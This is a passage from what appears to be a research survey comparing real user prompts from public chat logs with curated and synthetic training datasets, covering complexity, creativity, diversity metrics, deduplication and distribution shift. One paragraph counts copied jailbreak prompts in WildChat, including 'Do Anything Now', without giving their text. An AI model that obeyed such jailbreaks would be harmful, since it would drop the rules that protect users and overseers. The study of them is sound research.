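Evol-Instruct can imitate some of this. Its operation that adds input gives ChatGPT examples that resemble posts on programming forums. In one, the writer can't copy a file from a remote server and includes the failed command and its error message. The command contains a lowercase "-p" where the program requires a capital "-P", a typical mistake the writer hasn't noticed. But ChatGPT has to invent the code and the mistake in its own rewrites, and Alpaca's single prompts include no earlier conversation it could use.

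Automatic scores capture only part of the difference in complexity. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), GPT-4o-mini rated prompt complexity from 1 to 5. The average was 4.31 for WildBench and 3.85 for MT-Bench, a test with 80 handcrafted tasks. WildBench's prompts were also more than five times as long, at 499 tokens compared with 92. But the designers of both test sets wanted challenging prompts, so the comparison doesn't show how typical user prompts differ from training prompts.

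### Comparisons with the same annotator

In three studies, a single annotator scored both a chat log and curated datasets:

| Study | Annotator and measure | Chat log | Curated datasets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *WizardLM* | ChatGPT, one score for difficulty and complexity | ShareGPT | Alpaca and four rounds of Evol-Instruct | Evol-Instruct scored higher than ShareGPT and rose with each round |
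| Lu and colleagues | ChatGPT, number of tags | ShareGPT | more than a dozen, including Alpaca, Dolly and UltraChat | ShareGPT was among the four highest, with UltraChat and two Evol-Instruct sets |
| Du and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-32B, difficulty | LMSYS-Chat-1M | Alpaca, Magpie and their own synthetic set | their own set was the most difficult |

All three support the view that developers can produce synthetic prompts that are more demanding than many others. However, *WizardLM* and Lu and colleagues give different impressions of ShareGPT. In *WizardLM*, ChatGPT rated most ShareGPT prompts as easy or moderate, but Lu and colleagues' tag counts place it among the most complex datasets available, alongside two that had been deliberately made more complex with Evol-Instruct.

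Part of the reason may be that prompts with more parts get more tags, even if each part is easy. The number of messages may also matter. Lu and colleagues tagged each user message separately, but in their training experiments they averaged the tags over whole conversations. If they did the same when comparing datasets, ShareGPT's count would include the tags from every follow-up message, while each Alpaca conversation has only one user message. Zhu, Xu and colleagues found that ShareGPT conversations average 3.4 turns.

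The *WizardLM* comparison has a different weakness, because ChatGPT both wrote and rated the evolved prompts. Its instructions were to make them harder for systems like itself, and it may have given high scores to the kinds of wording it had used to make them look harder. It also rated the prompts one at a time, a method Liu and colleagues found unreliable.

The researchers attribute the low share of difficult prompts in ShareGPT partly to a shortage of expert annotators and the fatigue of writing complex prompts. That might apply to Dolly, but ShareGPT's users weren't annotators and had no reason to make their questions harder.

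No published study seems to apply the hardness score or the tag count separately to LMSYS-Chat-1M, WildChat and the main curated datasets. Zhu, Xu and colleagues scored prompts from both logs, ShareGPT, Dolly, OpenAssistant and UltraChat with the same annotator, but reported only the combined result. Separate distributions for each source would answer much of the question, although the team's data cleaning would still affect the comparison. *OpenDataArena* provides tools that score prompts on several measures of complexity and difficulty, so researchers wouldn't need to build their own.

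A fair comparison would use first messages from each dataset and an annotator that hadn't written any of them. It should report results with and without repeated templates, because a template's popularity matters for describing a chatbot's traffic but not for describing the range of requests. It should also separate pasted text from the user's own words, or a measure like Deita's could rank WildChat highly just because its messages are long.

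Measuring difficulty would require a separate test in which several models answer the same prompts and people check a sample of the grades. The results should include full distributions as well as averages, because a log that mixes greetings with server problems could have the same average as a dataset of moderately demanding exercises.

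## Creativity and variety: original requests and repeated ones

The claim that real prompts are more creative can mean three things. More users may ask for creative work such as stories and role-play, their tasks may need inventive solutions, or their prompts may differ more from one another. A prompt can support one of these claims without supporting the others. The rhyming Python script from Chatbot Arena and two invented prompts illustrate this:

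| Prompt | Asks for creative work? | Needs an inventive solution? | Unlike other prompts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Write a poem about autumn" | yes | no, a conventional poem will do | no, many people ask for this |
| A Python script whose lines rhyme in pairs when read aloud | partly, since it also has to run | yes | yes |
| A role-play in which the model is a retired pirate who gives tax advice | yes | a little, but the user has already had the main idea | yes, until other people copy it |

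The answers in the last column depend on the other prompts in the collection. The autumn poem would stand out in a dataset of algebra problems, and the pirate request would be routine in a log where one user had sent the same prompt 300 times. Arena-Hard's creativity criterion applies to one prompt at a time, so it can't measure variety.

### How much creative work people ask for

The evidence for more creative work is strongest in WildChat. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) examined more than 500,000 English conversations from WildChat's first release and found that over a third involved fiction, including original stories, role-play, fan fiction and erotica. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), a study of the web data that developers use for training, reports that more than 30% of WildChat conversations contain creative requests and that sexual role-play alone makes up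 12% of interactions.

The share is lower in the larger WildChat-4.8M. In *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find story requests among the dataset's English prompts of at least 20 words. The model labeled 275,635 prompts, or 10.8%, as story requests. In a check of 100 prompts, it missed no story requests, but 22% of the prompts it labeled as story requests were something else. If that error rate held throughout, the true share would be about 8.4%. The two WildChat figures aren't directly comparable, because Gupta and colleagues counted conversations rather than prompts, and the later release contains much more automated traffic.

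Curated datasets also vary, from 5% creative writing in Dolly to about 30% writing, brainstorming and advice in SmolTalk. LMSYS-Chat-1M has no comparable published figure. WildChat clearly has more creative requests than Dolly, but other logs may not have more than other curated datasets.

Creative requests for sexual content are almost absent from the older curated datasets. Zhao and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation tool on user messages from six datasets. It flagged 6.05% of the messages in WildChat and 3.08% of a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M, but only 0.01% in Alpaca and none in Dolly. It flagged 0.16% in ShareGPT, whose users chose which conversations to make public. About 89% of the flagged WildChat messages were sexual.

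Filtering out explicit prompts removes a lot of fiction. Deshmukh and colleagues classified 43.5% of the story prompts as explicit, compared with 8.5% of WildChat as a whole. The label covers sexual, fetish and body-humor content.

These figures are also a poor measure of how many users want creative work. The story prompts came from 14,404 IP addresses, with a median of two prompts per address but a mean of 19. A small number of very active addresses must have sent most of the prompts.

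### Prompts with many good answers

Researchers disagree about how open-ended WildChat's prompts are. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to classify 37,426 of them and found that 70% (26,070) allowed several good answers. Of these, 58% asked for creative content. But *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) says that the vast majority of WildChat prompts do not allow several valid answers.

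Most of the disagreement probably comes from which prompts each team considered. Jiang and colleagues started with single-message English conversations of 15 to 200 characters, which excludes most pasted documents and long pieces of code. They also had ambiguous prompts rewritten for clarity. Zhang and colleagues described the whole log, and their rules exclude requests to write code or rewrite a text.

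NoveltyBench tests whether models can give different good answers to the same prompt. It has 100 prompts that the researchers curated themselves and 1,000 from WildChat. The curated prompts ask for random choices ("Roll a make-believe 20-sided die"), facts with many possible answers ("List a capital city in Africa"), creative writing and opinions. The researchers chose the WildChat prompts in three steps:

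1. They removed inappropriate prompts with Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier.
2. They removed repeated entries from the same IP address, because a few heavy users had tilted the topics toward subjects such as anime.
3. GPT-4o selected English prompts that made one clear request and allowed several distinct answers. It agreed with human labels on 85 of 100 prompts.

The results include a story about a wizard who goes back in time to his own birth, a question about how to make a collage more interesting, and a request for the best free VPNs. Each has many possible good answers, but a good answer doesn't have to be inventive. For example, a request to roll a 20-sided die has 20 acceptable answers and requires no invention.

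To score a model, NoveltyBench collects ten responses to each prompt and sorts them into groups. Two responses belong together if a user who had seen one would gain nothing from the other. A small trained classifier makes this judgment. The number of groups is the number of distinct answers. A second score, utility, also takes quality into account:

utility = [(1 − p) / (1 − p¹⁰)] × Σ pⁱ⁻¹ nᵢ uᵢ, with i running from 1 to 10,

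where uᵢ is the quality of response i on a scale from 1 to 10, and nᵢ is 1 if the response is distinct from all earlier ones and 0 if it isn't. The value of p, 0.8, is the assumed chance that a user asks for another response after each one, so later responses count for less. A model that gave the same perfect answer ten times would score about 2.2.

Zhang and colleagues tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025 and reported results for all 1,100 prompts together. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the fewest distinct answers, with an average of 1.76 out of ten, and the tiny Llama 3.2-1B gave the most, with 6.74. Separate results for the two sets of prompts come from Inspect Evals' *NoveltyBench*, an independent implementation of the test, which ran GPT-4o mini in December 2025:

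| | Curated prompts | WildChat prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct answers out of ten | 2.86 | 2.59 |
| Utility out of ten | 3.23 | 3.58 |

The real prompts produced slightly fewer distinct answers but higher utility, so the responses were either better or more varied early on. Both differences are small and were measured on one older model. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), which uses both sources to study diversity, describes NoveltyBench's prompts as intentionally simple and WildChat's as more realistic and challenging.

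Only the curated prompts have human answers for comparison. When asked to name a dappled-gray filly, eight of the researchers suggested Jumpy, Maximus, Oolong, Winter, Teazle, Tony, Monte and Greg. Five responses from GPT-4o were three versions of "Silver Mist", plus "Luna Cascade" and "Luna Mist". Models roughly matched the human variety when the researchers kept asking for a different answer and left their earlier answers in the conversation.

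NoveltyBench therefore shows more about how models behave than about how much invention the prompts require. No published study seems to have measured this separately in logs and curated datasets. In fiction, at least, many users may not want much invention from the model. Gupta and colleagues found that WildChat users favor familiar genres, repetition and unusual combinations of story elements, which they often supply themselves.

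One user, for example, asked for a story about Meredith Lexington, a news editor who travels back to 1994 with a journalist. The prompt already contains the characters, the time travel and most of the plot. In a version sent 43 minutes later, Meredith's scarf is magical. Nine days later, the car can travel through time. Gupta and colleagues found more than 30 similar conversations about her. The premise is unusual and the task is creative, but the model mainly has to fill in the scenes. Each new version also adds little variety to the log.

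### Three measures of variety

The most widely available figures on variety use MTLD (measure of textual lexical diversity), which tracks how soon a text starts to repeat words. After each word, a program divides the number of different words so far by the total number so far. When this ratio falls to about 0.72, the count restarts with a new stretch of text. The score is roughly the average length of these stretches in words. In "the cat sat on the mat and the dog sat on the rug", the first stretch ends at the second "sat", because only seven of the first ten words are different.

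Zhu, Xu and colleagues calculated MTLD for 10,000 samples from each of 15 datasets, including SynthQuestions, the final version of their own synthetic dataset. These are eight of the results:

| Dataset | Origin of the prompts | MTLD |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | chat log | 86.6 |
| SynthQuestions | written by a model | 77.2 |
| Dolly | written by employees | 76.6 |
| UltraChat | written by a model | 73.9 |
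| OpenAssistant | written by volunteers | 69.6 |
| Alpaca | written by a model | 64.1 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | chat log | 59.9 |
| ShareGPT | chat log | 59.9 |

The two largest chat logs, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, are 26.6 points apart, near opposite ends of the range. The vocabulary of user prompts is more varied than that of Alpaca's model-written prompts in WildChat, but less varied in LMSYS-Chat-1M. These figures therefore don't support any general claim about the variety of real prompts.

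The MTLD scores may cover responses as well as prompts. The same set of statistics gives Alpaca an average of 74 tokens per turn, although its prompts average only about 20, so the token count must include the responses. If the MTLD scores include them too, part of the difference between WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from the chatbots, because ChatGPT wrote WildChat's responses and Vicuna wrote many of those in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Code could also lower the score for LMSYS-Chat-1M, because programs repeat the same names and commands.

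MTLD also misses most copying, because the calculation restarts every hundred words or so. A dataset of one 300-word template repeated 10,000 times would score about the same as a single copy. WildChat can therefore have the highest MTLD and still contain many duplicates.

Embedding spread compares meanings instead of words. An embedding model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, or vector, so that prompts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. For n prompts with vectors e₁, …, eₙ,

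spread = average of 1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) over all pairs of different prompts,

where the cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

Spread, the average distance between pairs of prompts, is high in almost any general dataset because most pairs are unrelated. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) measured a spread of 0.971 for answers by people and 0.951 for answers by models, although the vocabulary of the human answers grew much faster as the amount of text increased. Duplicates also barely change the spread. If a dataset contains five copies each of 10,000 different prompts, each prompt has only four duplicates among the other 49,999.

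The Vendi score handles copies better because it estimates an effective number of different items. For items that fall into clear categories, the effective number is the exponential of the entropy:

effective number = exp(−Σ qₖ ln qₖ),

where qₖ is the share of category k. Four equally common categories give 4. If one category is much more common than the others, the number is close to 1. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, applied this to requests for a metaphor about time. In 617 responses that each offered a single metaphor, recent models compared time to 11 different things, but 85% of the responses chose a river. The effective number was 1.86.

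Because prompts have no ready-made categories, the Vendi score starts from a table of similarities between all pairs. It divides the table by the number of prompts, finds its eigenvalues (numbers that show how the variation divides among independent directions), and uses these in place of category shares. The score is n if all n prompts are completely different and 1 if they are all identical. Making five copies of every prompt doesn't change the score. Zhu, Xu and colleagues found that SynthQuestions had the highest Vendi score of the synthetic datasets they compared, but they didn't include the chat logs.

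Zhao and colleagues tested variety in another way. They trained a separate Llama-2 model on the first prompts from each dataset and measured how well it predicted prompts from the others. The WildChat model predicted OpenAssistant and ShareGPT prompts better than any other model not trained on the dataset being tested, and came close to the best results on Alpaca and Dolly. This is better evidence than MTLD that WildChat covers much of what the other datasets contain. However, WildChat has many more prompts than Alpaca or Dolly, which may explain part of its advantage.

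### Repetition in the logs

Li, Chiang and Dunlap limited repeated prompts on Chatbot Arena to 25 copies each. The prompts affected were mostly greetings in various languages. They made up only 0.1% of the different prompts, but the limit removed about 8.6% of the votes. Such a limit doesn't catch prompts that reuse a template with different details each time. LMSYS-Chat-1M has many prompts of this kind, probably submitted by scripts, in two of its 20 topic groups, and Zheng and colleagues warn that the topic shares they report may not reflect real use.

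Users also copy imaginative prompts from one another. Zhao and colleagues counted how often seven popular jailbreaks appeared in WildChat. Jailbreaks are prompts meant to make a model ignore its rules, often by giving it a character to play. Many were exact copies of texts circulating online. One called Narotica appeared 3,903 times from 211 users, or about 18 times per user, and "Do Anything Now" appeared 2,337 times from 531 users. Each may have been original role-play when first written, but thousands of copies add almost nothing to WildChat's variety.

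Programs also produce repeated prompts. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes large families of near-identical WildChat prompts from bots that generate images or label data. Such a bot might insert a new subject into the same long instructions each time, so a search for exact duplicates would miss these prompts.

Users repeat story requests more deliberately. Deshmukh and colleagues compared the openings of their 275,635 story prompts and linked any two that shared at least half of their three-token sequences. Only 68,271 prompts had no near-duplicate. The other 207,364 formed 22,999 groups, averaging nine prompts each. Counting each group once leaves 91,270 separate story ideas, about a third of the original total.

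Users edit the plot most often, but they also swap characters, settings or whole fictional worlds, such as *Dragon Ball Z* for *Gilmore Girls*. In 94.2% of cases, the edited prompt is in a different conversation from the version it most resembles. A study that uses only first messages can therefore count one person's many drafts as unrelated requests.

How much of this repetition remains in a dataset depends on how researchers remove duplicates. The 30 or so prompts about Meredith Lexington would fare very differently under three of the rules in use:

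| Rule | Versions kept |
|---|---|
| Li, Chiang and Dunlap: at most 25 copies of the most common prompts | all, if no two are identical |
| Karvonen and colleagues: at most five prompts with the same first 100 characters | up to five for each opening |
| Zhu, Xu and colleagues: one prompt from each group with an embedding similarity above 0.85 | probably one |

The strictest rule may also remove prompts that are truly different. Schaeffer and colleagues found that among responses to the same prompt, 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas still had a similarity above 0.8. They measured responses rather than prompts, and the right cutoff varies between embedding models, but the same problem could occur with prompts. Two requests for a poem about autumn could have a high similarity score even if one is for a comic poem for a harvest party and the other is for an elegy.

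## Which users the logs represent, and how their prompts change

Each public chat log covers only people who found a particular free website or chose to share their conversations. Researchers still often treat these logs as representative of AI use in general. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), for example, describes WildChat as covering "the full range of how people actually use AI", although the study excludes conversations labeled explicit or adversarial.

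### Who used the free sites

Zheng and colleagues say that most visitors to their site were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. They warn that everyday users may behave differently. The site also encouraged testing by regularly publishing a ranking of the models.

People testing a model choose prompts for different reasons than people who need the output. The Chatbot Arena request for ten sentences ending in "apple" is a good test because anyone can see which sentences fail, but few people need the sentences. Testers can also stop once they have seen the answer. An early release of 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations averages 1.2 rounds, compared with 2.0 for LMSYS-Chat-1M, which includes ordinary chats with a single model.

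Even on one site, the prompts varied with the model. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged user messages in 3.2% of conversations with Vicuna-13B, the site's default model, but in 22.8% of those with the larger Vicuna-33B. Zheng and colleagues don't explain the difference. A few persistent users may have caused it, or people may have learned that the larger model rarely refused.

The Allen Institute for AI says that WildChat's page mainly attracted developers and people connected to the IT sector, and that the conversations often lean toward technical topics. The task labels don't clearly show this lean, since writing was far more common than coding in the WildChat paper's sample. The institute also warns that people who don't need an account may have conversations they would avoid on a service that requires registration. This warning fits the data better, as it could help explain the large amount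 of sexual role-play.

### What the companies' own studies show

AI companies can study many more of their users. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) analyzed a representative sample of conversations from OpenAI's consumer product. About 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025. Early users were disproportionately male, but the gender gap later narrowed sharply, and use grew faster in lower-income countries. Logs from 2023 therefore come from a time when even ChatGPT's users were less like the general population.

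Practical guidance, information and writing together accounted for nearly 80% of ChatGPT conversations, while programming was a relatively small share. The United Nations University's summary of the study, *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*, lists practical guidance first, at around 29%. This category includes workout plans and tutoring. Messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to more than 70% in a year.

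Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), the latest edition of its usage study, classifies conversations by what Claude produced. It covers ordinary chats and Cowork, an Anthropic product for longer tasks.

| Source | Writing | Code |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat, 2023–24 | 61.9% | 6.7% |
| ChatGPT, to July 2025 | at most about 29% | a relatively small share |
| Claude chat and Cowork, 2026 | about a third | about a sixth |

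The ChatGPT writing figure is an upper limit, assuming that practical guidance is the largest category. The three studies also define writing differently, but WildChat's share is so much higher that definitions alone probably don't explain it. LMSYS-Chat-1M differs from ChatGPT in the opposite direction, because Zheng and colleagues found that most of its questions were about coding and software. Neither log matches ChatGPT's mix of tasks, and there is no reason to expect that combining them would.

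Users also differ between companies. Personal use made up around 35% of Claude conversations on weekdays and just under 50% on weekends, well below ChatGPT's share of non-work messages. Part of the gap may come from coursework, which Anthropic counts separately. Roughly 30% of respondents to Anthropic's user survey worked in computing and mathematical jobs, which make up only 4% of US jobs. Claude's users are therefore no better a standard for "real users" in general.

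*Enabling independent research* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how three outside groups studied Claude conversations in spring 2026 without being able to read them. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for each conversation, and the researchers saw only the combined results. They first tested their questions on WildChat as a stand-in, where they could check the answers against the text. Some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories for Claude conversations, which Anthropic attributes to WildChat's skew toward casual and creative use.

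Company studies have their own gaps. Gupta and colleagues point out that recent company reports don't mention erotic conversations, although the companies may have included them in a broader category. In *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Guo quotes Stanford researcher Anka Reuel as saying that no independent source exists to corroborate the reports. Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, which provides an independent check by combining conversations from seven existing datasets. Researchers collected those conversations with users' consent, so they cover only people who agreed to share them.

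### What chat logs leave out

Even a representative sample of chats would miss a growing part of AI use. Anthropic reports that its users increasingly give Claude long tasks to do on its own, through Cowork or the coding agent Claude Code.

The change affects what a prompt needs to contain. A coding agent can open the project's files and run the program, so "fix the login bug" may be enough. In an ordinary chat, that prompt would be too vague without the code. Users also send fewer messages. When Claude writes a blog post or article, the median chat or Cowork conversation has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session has a single human prompt.

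File uploads have a similar effect. LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat contain only text, so users who wanted help with a document had to paste it in or describe it. In a product that accepts files, the user may attach the document and type only "summarize this". The long prompts in the older logs are partly due to the lack of file uploads.

### How users form habits

*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* suggests that users don't all learn to write prompts in the same way, so it matters more which users a log includes. Zhu and colleagues tracked the tasks of 2,032 long-term WildChat users separately from the all-purpose wording around each request. They counted a task or wording as new if it differed enough from everything the same user had sent before.

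The number of tasks kept rising steadily, but the number of wordings soon leveled off. For a user's first n conversations, the averages closely follow two formulas:

tasks ≈ 0.645n + 0.898

wordings ≈ 1.004 ln(n + 0.768) + 0.450

| Conversations | Different tasks | Different wordings |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 7.3 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 13.8 | 3.5 |

Users also showed no sign of converging on a shared expert style. The average distance between different users' wording stayed at about 0.156, on a scale where identical texts score 0, compared with 0.08 to 0.11 for consecutive conversations by the same user.

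Users tended to keep using the words they used early on. Among people who used "please" in their first five conversations, 29% of later prompts contained it, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as an effect of early experience, and their statistical model gives each user a separate baseline to account for personality. But early use of "please" is also fixed for each user, so the model can't fully separate a new habit from politeness the user already had. The researchers acknowledge that their data can't establish causes.

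Switching to a new model seemed to disrupt users' habits. Among 246 WildChat users who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the first GPT-4 prompts differed more in wording from the last GPT-3.5 prompts than those last prompts differed from one another. These users may have been experimenting again, or saving different tasks for the stronger model.

Because of these habits, heavy users can greatly reduce the variety of wording in a log. A thousand prompts from one person may cover hundreds of tasks but phrase them in only a handful of ways. A sample with a few prompts from each of many people would vary much more in wording.

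### Training on one set of users and testing on another

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, tested what happens when a model learns from one group's prompts and then answers another's. Such a difference between training prompts and later ones is called prompt distribution shift. Their method, LENS, uses the first message and response from English conversations in the version of WildChat without toxic material. They created 192 settings, each of which compares two models:

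| What differs | Settings | Training pairs per model | The mismatched model learns from | The matching model learns from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 10,000 | earlier months only | all months up to and including the test month |
| User group | 56 | 10,000 | another group | the test group |
| Place | 72 | 5,000 | another place | the test place |

The "months" are twelve equal, consecutive portions of the log. The user groups are based on when people first appeared (early, middle or late) and how many prompts they sent per day (few, some or many). One of the nine combinations had too little data, which left eight groups. The nine places include California, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo.

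The researchers fine-tuned three base models (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama 3 8B) on each of 27 training sets, producing 81 models. They trained each model for one pass through the data and adjusted only a small set of added parameters. The matching and mismatched models then answered the same 100 test prompts in each setting. GPT-4o made 57,600 comparisons between their responses, each time choosing the better one or declaring a tie.

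Separately, Seegmiller and Preum measured how similar the mismatched model's training prompts were to the test prompts. Their main measure, MAUVE, works in four steps:

1. Turn 1,000 prompts from each set into vectors that represent their meaning.
2. Group similar vectors into clusters, and record the share of each set in each cluster. Call the two lists of shares P and Q.
3. Mix the lists in every proportion, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, with λ between 0 and 1. For each mixture, calculate how far P and Q are from R, using KL(P‖R) = Σ Pₖ ln(Pₖ/Rₖ) and the same formula for Q.
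4. Plot the point with coordinates exp(−c·KL(Q‖R)) and exp(−c·KL(P‖R)) for each mixture, where c is a constant, usually 5. The score is the area under the resulting curve.

A score of 1 means that the two sets have the same mix of prompts, and a score near 0 means that they barely overlap. To get a feel for the scale, suppose there are only two clusters, coding and writing:

| Coding share in one set | Coding share in the other | MAUVE |
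|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 25% | about 0.56 |
| 90% | 10% | about 0.08 |
| 100% | 0% | about 0.004 |

These are the average results for WildChat, with the outcomes from the mismatched model's point of view:

| What differs | MAUVE | Lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |
| Nothing (random samples) | 0.96 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

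The outcomes don't quite add up to 100%, perhaps because GPT-4o sometimes gave no usable verdict. The three base models had similar results.

Averaged over all the settings, GPT-4o preferred the matching model's response to the mismatched model's in 73% of comparisons. In their abstract, Seegmiller and Preum describe this as a large performance drop, with a "73% average loss", which is easy to misread as a fall in accuracy. The loss rate doesn't show how much worse the mismatched models' responses were, so they could have been slightly worse or useless.

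Models trained on data from different time periods performed fairly similarly. Excluding ties, the model whose training period didn't match the test period lost about 54% of the comparisons, and it tended to lose more often as the gap between the two periods grew.

### Why similar user groups had such high loss rates

Prompts from different user groups were slightly more alike than prompts from different periods, with a MAUVE of 0.61 compared with 0.54. It is therefore puzzling that the mismatched model lost about twice as often in the user-group comparison.

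The way the researchers built the matching training sets probably explains much of this. In one example, the test prompts come from month 7, and the mismatched model learned from months 0 to 3. The matching model's 10,000 pairs are a random sample from months 0 to 7, so about half come from the same months the other model learned from, and only an eighth come from month 7. With so much in common, the two models should perform similarly. In this example, the mismatched Qwen2.5-7B lost 53% of the comparisons, won 30% and tied 15%.

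For user groups and places, all of the matching model's data comes from the group or place being tested. MAUVE doesn't capture this difference, because it compares the test prompts only with the mismatched model's training data. For Tokyo and California, for example, MAUVE was 0.54, the same as the average for time, but the loss rate was 77%.

This still doesn't fully explain why the mismatched models won only 1% or 2% of the comparisons. Both models in each pair started from the same base model and learned from responses by the same family of OpenAI models. For an ordinary request, such as writing a CV based on a job description, we would expect each to write the better response fairly often.

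Better training data for one group can't be the main reason the mismatched models lost. The researchers tested every pair of groups in both directions, and a model with better training data should have done well on the other group's prompts too. Yet the mismatched models lost heavily in almost every setting.

A more likely reason is that some test prompts closely resembled the matching model's training prompts. Seegmiller and Preum made sure the training and test sets didn't overlap, but they don't say they kept each user's prompts in only one set. The matching model could therefore have been trained on one version of a request that a user often repeated and tested on another.

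Variations of one template, which asks for a very short reply to post in a discussion, came up several times among prompts sampled from high-volume users. Both of the Massachusetts examples ask for a "vividly detailed" story, and both of the Pennsylvania examples ask for a script about American college sports. These similarities look more like the habits of a few heavy users than differences between the two states.

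Exact copies of prompts may also have remained. The researchers say they kept only unique prompts, but they report 479,000 conversations both before and after this step. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* counts 478,498 English conversations in WildChat and doesn't mention removing duplicates. WildChat users often repeat prompts, so removing duplicates should have noticeably lowered the count.

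Language may contribute to the results for places. Seegmiller and Preum kept only conversations WildChat labels as English, but one of their Paris examples is in French. If many such prompts remained, a model using Parisian data would have been trained on more French prompts than one using data from Michigan.

A useful control would be to train two models on separate samples from the same group and compare them head to head. They should win about equally often, and any large gap would indicate a problem with the method. Another control would be to keep each user's prompts entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. Without these checks, the study supports training on prompts from the people a model will serve, but it gives little idea of how much this training would help with new users from the same group.

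### Longer prompts and more implicit requests

Seegmiller and Preum also read 90 pairs of prompts to see what had changed, including 30 pairs from different periods. They found that later prompts tended to be longer and more structured, with explicit instructions about format. In one pair, the prompt from month 4 was "Make up sentences with this word: impartial", and the prompt from month 9 was a detailed template for generating image descriptions.

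At first this seems to contradict Šekrst and Karlić, who found that ChatGPT users named the action they wanted less often in 2025 than in 2023. Politeness markers such as "please" also became less common, falling from 16.2% to 10.9% of requests and questions.

But both findings can be true, partly because they concern different properties. A user can specify the format without naming the task, for example by pasting in an essay and adding "bullet points, 100 words". Šekrst and Karlić found seven prompts in the 2023 sample and eleven in the 2025 sample that combine a question with a constraint on the answer, such as "Limit your answer to yes or no". These are too few to establish a trend.

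The researchers also chose their prompts differently. Šekrst and Karlić drew random samples, while Seegmiller and Preum paired training prompts highly typical of the earlier data with test prompts unlike it. If most of the earlier prompts were short and simple, this method would tend to select long or elaborate later prompts, even if the typical later prompt hadn't changed. They describe the reading as exploratory and don't claim it applies to prompts in general.

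The sources and periods differ too. WildChat's first release ends in April 2024, and the 2025 prompts come from conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share. *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, which uses both ShareChat and the later WildChat release, warns that comparisons between the two datasets reflect differences in how researchers collected the data, where users live and which models they used. We therefore can't conclude from the two findings that prompts first became more detailed and then less so.

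Prompts may also be getting longer for some users and shorter for others, which an average could hide. Some people build long templates and reuse them, while others learn that a fragment is enough. Šekrst and Karlić suggest such a split between technical users, who write increasingly detailed instructions, and everyone else.

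## Whether training on real prompts gives better models

The case for training on users' prompts has three premises:

1. Users' prompts differ from the prompts in curated datasets.
2. A model answers better if its training prompts resemble the ones it will receive.
3. When a model trained on a chat log does better, the cause is the log's prompts, not the responses attached to them.

The comparisons so far support the first premise, although the differences vary from log to log. Only training experiments can test the other two.

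What a developer should do depends on the third premise. If a model trained on WildChat beats one trained on Alpaca, the responses may be the reason, since GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote WildChat's and an older OpenAI model wrote Alpaca's. In that case, the developer could get the same benefit by having a stronger model answer Alpaca's prompts again, without collecting anyone's conversations. To find out, researchers have to change the prompts while one model writes all the responses, or change the responses while keeping the prompts the same.

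### The first comparisons

OpenAI made an early version of the argument in its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 separately on FLAN and on the training data of a model called T0, both built from templated academic tasks. They compared the resulting models with InstructGPT on prompts that customers had sent to OpenAI. Human labelers preferred InstructGPT's responses to the FLAN model's 78% of the time and to the T0 model's 79% of the time. The paper attributes this partly to a mismatch in tasks, since academic datasets concentrate on classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of what customers asked for.

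But InstructGPT had other advantages. It was tuned on full responses written by people, while many FLAN responses are a single label, and it was then trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences. A version without reinforcement learning also beat the FLAN and T0 models, so that stage can't fully explain the result. However, hired labelers wrote almost nine in ten of that version's training prompts. The result shows that templated academic tasks prepared models poorly for customers' requests, but it doesn't show that a developer needs the customers' own prompts.

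In 2023, two teams trained Llama-2-7B on chat logs and compared the results with Vicuna, which learned from ShareGPT:

| Model | Training conversations | Who wrote the responses | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighQuality-7B | 45,000 from LMSYS-Chat-1M | OpenAI's and Anthropic's models | 6.03 |
| Upvote-7B | 39,000 from LMSYS-Chat-1M, chosen by users' votes | open models | 5.86 |
| WildLlama | WildChat up to July 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 | 6.35 |
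| Vicuna-7B | ShareGPT | ChatGPT | 6.17 or 6.13 |

Zheng and colleagues, who trained the first two models, conclude that LMSYS-Chat-1M's prompts are about as good as ShareGPT's, because HighQuality-7B came close to Vicuna with less than a tenth of the training text. They attribute Upvote-7B's lower score to the open models' responses. That is plausible, but Upvote-7B was also trained on different prompts and on little more than half as much text as HighQuality-7B.

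Zhao and colleagues trained WildLlama on WildChat with Vicuna's settings. In direct comparisons on MT-Bench, WildLlama beat Vicuna 31% of the time, lost 20% and tied the rest. WildChat's responses may have helped, since GPT-4 generated about a quarter of those in the full release.

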